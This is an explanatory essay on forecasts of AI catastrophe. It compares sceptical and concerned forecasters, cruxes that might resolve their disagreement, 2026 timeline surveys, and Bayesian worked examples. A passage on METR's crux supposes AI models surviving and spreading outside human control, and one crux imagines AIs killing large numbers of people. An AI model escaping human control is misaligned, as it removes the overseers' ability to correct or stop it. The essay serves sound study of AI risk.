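|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptical) | 0.20% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

The two camps' estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe now differ by 22.7 percentage points. That gap would grow to about 30 points after a dangerous finding and shrink to about 19 without one. The researchers gave the finding a compromise probability of 22% and, measuring disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the expected gap at 21.5 points. Weighting the two gaps directly by their probabilities gives 21.7.

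Yael should expect no narrowing. Because she is coherent, she expects her future credence to equal her present one on average, and she has no reason to expect Blake's to move much either. At her 31.5% chance of a dangerous finding, the expected gap is still 22.7 points. At Blake's 15%, it is about 20.9, because he thinks the evaluators will probably find nothing and Yael will then become less worried. The expected convergence in percentage points therefore comes entirely from their disagreement about what the evaluators will find.

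The same reasoning explains how a crux can widen a disagreement. The question about alignment researchers would increase the gap between its median pair by about 10% in expectation. Riley would go from 30% to 15% if the researchers became less worried and to about 34% if they didn't. Claire would stay at one in a billion either way. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't change their minds, though Claire was more confident.

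Participants also had trouble predicting how events would change their estimates. One question asked about two separate events in which AIs kill large and increasing numbers of people. After ten minutes' thought, concerned participants' median estimate of the risk of catastrophe if this happened was 37%. After about an hour's thought, it was 17%, lower than the group's starting median. Concerned participants also tended to say that new policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet some lowered them substantially during the project because governments were paying more attention to AI.

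Nearly all the cruxes have deadlines around 2030. The exception, about whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% in a single year, runs until 2070. December 2026 is too early for any of them to have resolved "no", though an event that has already happened can resolve one as "yes". The question about novel mathematics is a natural candidate for an early "yes" after the early Olympiad gold, but that answer would leave the median concerned participant at 20% and the median sceptic at 0.12%. Some questions could therefore resolve well before 2030 without bringing the camps closer to agreement.

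### How forecasts changed in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey in April and May that repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040. Participants answered on a ten-point scale on which credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the groups.

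On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The median expert expects AI to complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate, in 2030, and the median superforecaster expects this in 2028.

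Progress was quick even while the survey was running. Both groups' median forecasts for the longest such task AI would manage by the end of 2026 were about three and a half hours, up from an hour and a half in April. On May 8, METR reported just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This shows that AI can do longer tasks, but it doesn't settle the METR crux, which is whether models can survive and spread outside human control.

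Specialised forecasters moved in the same direction. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, reports slightly shorter timelines than before. The group was also somewhat more confident in its forecasts because it had improved its model and had better evidence.

Forecasts that dangerous AI will arrive earlier should matter to sceptics who argued in 2023 that 2100 is too soon for it. One of them said his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. If he now expects such AI decades earlier than he did then, he should raise his credence in catastrophe by 2100, unless he has also become more confident that people will control it.

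But the camps could agree on when powerful AI will arrive and still disagree about how dangerous it is. In 2023 they already agreed that AI would very likely outdo humans at nearly all cognitive work by 2100. The 2026 survey had no question about catastrophe. In that survey, 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. The superforecasters may have come to expect powerful AI sooner without becoming more afraid of it.

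### How far shared evidence moves each expert

Suppose the two invented experts agree that some new finding is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. Under Bayes' rule, each expert multiplies their odds of catastrophe by this factor of 2, called the likelihood ratio. The concerned expert's odds go from 0.25 to 0.50, so her credence rises from 0.20 to 0.33. The sceptic's odds and credence both go from about 0.001 to 0.002.

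As with the worrying laboratory result, the gap between them grows, here from 20 percentage points to 33. The ratio of about 250 needed to bring the sceptic to 0.20 is roughly what eight independent findings of this strength provide together, since 2⁸ = 256. The table shows how both experts respond as such findings accumulate:

| Number of findings | Concerned expert | Sceptical expert | Gap in percentage points |
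|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.001 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.002 | 33 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.016 | 78 |
| 8 | 0.985 | 0.204 | 78 |
| 12 | 0.999 | 0.804 | 20 |

By the time the sceptic is as worried as the concerned expert was at the start, the concerned expert is almost certain of catastrophe. It takes twelve findings for the gap between them to shrink back to its original size. Worrying evidence will eventually bring the experts together, but for a long time it makes their disagreement look worse.

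Reassuring evidence narrows the gap at once. A finding that is twice as likely if no catastrophe is coming would take the concerned expert from 0.20 to 0.11 and the sceptic from 0.001 to 0.0005. The METR crux would probably bring the camps closer in the same way, mainly through the concerned participants lowering their estimates if the evaluators found nothing.

Real experts also disagree about likelihood ratios, and sceptics sometimes have the larger ones. Yael's forecasts imply that her odds of catastrophe would rise by a factor of about 1.5 if METR found that models had dangerous abilities, while the median sceptic's figures imply a factor of about 10. Such a finding would surprise the sceptics much more, because they think models will rarely have these abilities unless the danger is real. Even so, a factor of 10 would raise the sceptical expert's probability only from 0.001 to about 0.01.

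### From short-range skill to the year 2100

Evidence about the forecasters could also help an outsider choose between the camps if people who forecast well over a few years also forecast well over a century, but there is little evidence that they do. Most research on forecasting skill concerns political questions that resolve within two years, and in one large project the average question was open for 214 days. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a study of 25-year forecasts in which experts beat a simple extrapolation from past frequencies on at least some types of question, but were much less accurate than they were on forecasts of two years or less.

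Forecasters can also score well on short-range questions by always expecting little change, a habit that may not help with the long-range one. The formula that predicted no change did well in the tournament partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen. Someone with this habit would score well on such questions whether or not AI is going to transform the world. The experts' better results on the four AI questions are more relevant, but those questions were about how fast AI improves, and the camps disagree mainly about what will happen once it is very capable.

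An outsider who at first trusts the two invented experts equally would have a credence of 0.1005 in catastrophe. She then concludes from the tournament that people like the concerned expert understand AI progress better. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that whoever understands progress better also judges the danger better, her credence rises only to about 0.12. For it to rise much further, she would need a reason to think that the two skills nearly always go together.

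The record on catastrophe itself will be even less informative, because catastrophe can happen only once. If the concerned expert spreads her 0.20 evenly over the 74 years from 2027 to 2100, she gives each year about a 0.3% chance of catastrophe, provided that none has happened yet, while the sceptic gives it about 0.0014%. The sceptic will get the better score in every year without a catastrophe, whether or not his low credence was justified, and the concerned expert always thought this probable.

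A year without a catastrophe is only about 0.3% more likely by the sceptic's credences than by the concerned expert's. After ten such years, an outsider who began by trusting them equally should give the concerned expert's view a probability of 49.2% instead of 50%. Her own credence in a catastrophe by 2100 would have fallen to about 0.18, only because ten of the dangerous years had passed. The sceptic gives a probability of 0.999 to the whole period passing without a catastrophe, and the concerned expert gives it 0.80, so that outcome is about 1.25 times as likely by his credences as by hers. If it happened, the outsider would still give her view a probability of about 44%.

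The concerned expert may instead expect the danger to come in the decade after AI overtakes humans. Quiet years before then would not help the outsider judge which expert is right. A quiet decade afterwards would favour the other expert by the same factor of 1.25, but the outsider would have that evidence sooner. A catastrophe would favour the concerned expert by a factor of 200, but it might leave nobody alive to use the evidence.
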